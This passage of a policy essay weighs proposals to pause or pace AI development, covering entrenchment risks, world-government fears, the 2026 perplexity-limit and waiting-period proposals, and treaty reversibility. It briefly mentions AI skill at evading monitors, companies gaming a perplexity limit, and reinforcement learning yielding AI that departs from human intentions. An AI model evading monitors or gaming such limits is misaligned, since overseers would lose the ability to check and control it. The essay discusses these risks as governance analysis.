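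He thinks small delays could lead there. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month, which it could do alone without losing its lead. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and then several more, each time with better information and better AI advice. Similarly, a global convention given one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI might instead agree on a temporary one that lasted a year.

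MacAskill presents repeatedly extending a pause on AI as the benign counterpart of lock-in escape velocity, in which a regime uses each period in power to secure a longer one. The resemblance is also a problem, because people who want AI to advance quickly might oppose even a one-month pause if its supporters openly hoped to extend it, and a government that enjoyed controlling AI could use the same series of extensions to keep that control. The two processes differ only if each extension needs fresh consent from people who can refuse.

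### How a halt could entrench whoever runs it

Monitoring could start with a few companies, whose data centres are hard to hide. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee their AI agents. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures.

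A halt to AI development would get harder to enforce over time. Suppose that training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips today. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, training the same model would take about 400 chips after five years and fewer than two after ten. Even if the halt slowed research so much that efficiency doubled only every two years, training the model would take about 3,000 chips after a decade. To keep the halt equally effective, governments would have to inspect far more computers or ban research on better algorithms. They might also want to use advanced AI to find violators, but exempting the enforcer from the halt would give it technology that everyone else had given up.

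How a slowdown affects existing leaders depends on its form. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both have to stop at the same level of ability for a year, the rival catches up. If both instead work at half speed, the rival needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level, so the lead doubles in calendar time. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That makes the plan easier for American companies to accept but gives everybody else a reason to be suspicious of it.

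Stagnation would also remove one threat to established rulers. If a dictator had a 2% yearly risk of losing power and half of that risk came from new technology, ending invention would double his expected time in office from 50 years to 100. This would entrench him but fall far short of lock-in, because he would still age and need soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

Halting AI development after machines had replaced human soldiers would be far more dangerous than halting it before, because the ban would end technological change just as technological maturity would. An early halt therefore carries less risk of permanent rule, although it would have to last longer to prevent the same dangers.

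### World government and the fear of technology

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs were not a black ball because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would have done it, and no city would have been safe.

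Bostrom hypothesises that if invention continues, some discoveries will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause destruction. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true. He doubts that anyone could stop invention altogether, so he sees extremely effective policing and effective global government as the remaining general remedies.

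However, governments can often control a dangerous technology without controlling everybody. Inspectors monitor enriched uranium, and they could monitor large orders of AI chips or synthetic DNA. Bostrom's argument for watching every citizen applies only to a weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials, and nobody has shown that such a weapon exists. This is a good reply for now, but it would be weaker for AI if dangerous systems came to need fewer chips.

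Caplan fears a world government created to prevent disasters more than the disasters themselves. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. People under such a government would have no freer country to flee to. He warned that alarm about other disasters, such as environmental collapse, might persuade people to create one.

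Caplan's numbers are intuitions, but the 250-fold difference between them shows how much he thinks depends on the world keeping separate governments. A treaty can limit a technology and still leave governments separate. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, so decades of nuclear agreements did not merge the world's states. His warning therefore counts heavily against a single world authority with its own police, but much less against countries that each enforce a shared limit at home. The shared limit would still make those countries more alike, and a dissident who wanted to work on the forbidden technology could not escape the limit by moving from one to another.

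The investor Peter Thiel has put a similar fear in religious terms. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that a modern Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk and promising to regulate science to prevent them. Thiel also thinks that technology has largely stagnated since about 1970 and that institutions built on the expectation of growth break down without it.

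Douthat replied that the Antichrist might use the things Thiel was investing in. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. Fear of technology may lead people to demand a world government, but that government would use advanced technology to keep control. Fear alone may also not be enough to create such a government. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority whose punishments no country could veto. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan failed. Thiel's warning is strongest against a permanent ban justified by an open-ended emergency, and weak against a delay of a few weeks.

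### The proposals of 2026

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

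The measure they favour is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of its training:

perplexity = e<sup>*L*</sup>

Here *L*, the pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the word that came next. A model that assigns every correct word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and one that assigns 20% has a perplexity of 5, so a lower score is better. The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He published the company's scores even though, he said, this gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

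Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Models improve a great deal in a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and get rewards for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored only 137 on Anthropic's scale of general ability and o3 scored 149.

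Such a limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could cheat. For example, an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, and so could stay within the limit. The three would still welcome a perplexity limit lasting at least a few months as one part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan wants companies to track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research.

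Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, prefers limiting the speed of AI development to stopping or pausing it, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He wants American law to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and to set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic has promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving its successors until 14 days after training ends, but Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

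If companies produce a new generation of models every six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%. But the rule has more effect as AI development speeds up. When each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, however quickly the models work, and a 90-day wait allows only four. METR had found earlier in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

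Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. During the delay the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems, though the count does not show how serious they were.

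Critics suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic had also called for a pause earlier, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) names the heads of Meta and Nvidia among those who want to press ahead, and Nvidia sells the chips. The suspicion is more plausible for Anthropic's proposed law than for its own promises, because a delay that applies only to Anthropic clearly puts it at a disadvantage.

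UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for rules on AI but not for a halt. He wants countries to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight, which could begin with common safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His plan would give a voice to countries that have no leading AI company, but those countries could not make the United States or China comply.

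The US and Chinese governments have not gone that far. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September 2026 to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help the two sides respond to an accident, but it would not by itself limit what either builds.

| Proposal | Duration | Enforcer | How it ends | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
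| Altman and Brockman's ability limits | Until safeguards are adequate | None named | Limits loosen as safety and human abilities improve | Companies just behind the leader |
| Kaplan's wider measures | No fixed period | None yet | Depends on the limits companies adopt | Companies that a limit on loss alone would hold back |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per model | Anthropic | Automatically, though Anthropic may lengthen it | Rivals that do not copy it |
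| Guterres's framework | Agreement within a year, then open-ended | Independent overseers, not yet chosen | No exit clause so far | Countries without leading AI companies |
| US–China incident hotline | Unspecified | The two governments | Unspecified | The two leading powers |

None of these would come close to creating a world government, and most would be easy to abandon. Their current weakness is that they may not slow anything down. But open-ended agreements with no named enforcer can become stricter after a frightening accident, when governments write rules in a hurry, so governments should agree beforehand on how they end.

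### Keeping a halt reversible

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had nearly every feature that people now suggest for a temporary halt to AI development. It came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. They hold a review conference every five years, and any member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Control is divided among national governments, international inspectors and the UN Security Council.

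The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty also preserved the advantage of the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. It let them keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and all five still have them.

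In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. The countries without nuclear weapons gave up the threat to let it lapse, which had been their best means of pressing the five nuclear-armed members to disarm. At later review conferences, members could complain about the lack of progress but could not end the treaty, and in 2015 and 2022 they could not even agree on a final statement. Amending the treaty is harder still, because each of the five can block a change. North Korea did use the exit clause, but its case is not an encouraging example of reversibility, since it announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

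An expiry date can also end an agreement before a replacement is in place. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a single extension of up to five years. It expired in February 2026 with no successor.

What happens when countries disagree about continuing a halt on AI matters more than how often they meet to review it. Suppose three blocs review a halt once a year, and each bloc independently has a 70% chance of wanting to continue it at each review.

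| Rule at each review | Chance of continuing | Average length of halt | Chance of surviving ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends unless all three renew it | 34% | 1.5 years | 0.002% |
| The majority decides | 78% | 4.6 years | 9% |
| It continues unless all three end it | 97% | 37 years | 76% |

Opinion is the same in every row, yet the average halt lasts about 25 times as long under the last rule as under the first. Real governments do not decide afresh each year, so actual halts would vary more in length. Dividing control among blocs makes a halt easy to end if every bloc must renew it, but hard to end if every bloc must agree to end it. Amodei's proposed law partly follows the second pattern. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal government, and those rules would remain after a federal repeal. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on this with approval in *On Dario’s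 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A halt on AI could be made easy to start but need wider support the longer it lasted, a compromise that South Africa's constitution uses for states of emergency. A state of emergency there lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60%. The drawback for AI is that a minority could block an extension while the danger was still real.

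Any such rule must also keep working if the balance of power changes. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty large enough to deter a government today may no longer deter it once AI has made it much richer. A government that gained a decisive lead during a halt might ignore the expiry date. Patell and Guest therefore also consider arrangements that would make breaking a promise difficult or impossible. For a halt, several countries might each hold part of the monitoring system, so that none could run it alone after the agreement lapsed.

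### Slowing everything or slowing one thing

A general slowdown would hold back technologies that help citizens as well as those that help rulers. It would delay vaccines and cheap energy, and the harm would fall mainly on people alive today. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown of the whole economy would also raise Friedman's worry that people become less tolerant when their incomes stop rising.

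Limits on a single technology avoid most of this, and they have worked before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers seem to have complied. Seven months later, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules, which officials relaxed as the feared accidents did not happen. The pause was short and covered few experiments, and the scientists who requested it wanted it to end. AI companies have far more money at stake than those biologists did, so they would be harder to persuade to pause voluntarily.

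The current debate is also fairly narrow. The introduction to the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self improvement* calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question about pacing. Limiting that use would still let hospitals and businesses use existing models, and it would address the part of AI progress most likely to give someone a sudden lead.

Narrow limits have their own difficulties. Researchers may shift to whatever the rule leaves out, as Kaplan expects them to do with reinforcement learning. Regulators have to know in advance which technologies are dangerous, and they are likely to know least about the newest ones. Favouring defensive inventions, as Buterin suggests, has the same problem.

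For preventing lock-in, though, autonomous weapons are an easier target to identify, because regimes have so often depended on people who could refuse an order. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres has called for urgent talks on a binding treaty on these weapons and insists that decisions to kill must stay with humans. Such a treaty could leave medicine, science and most of the economy to advance at full speed. How well it protected against permanent rule would depend on the details. If it let one loyal officer approve ten thousand strikes by machine, a human would still be making the decision, but a ruler would no longer need an army of people willing to carry it out.
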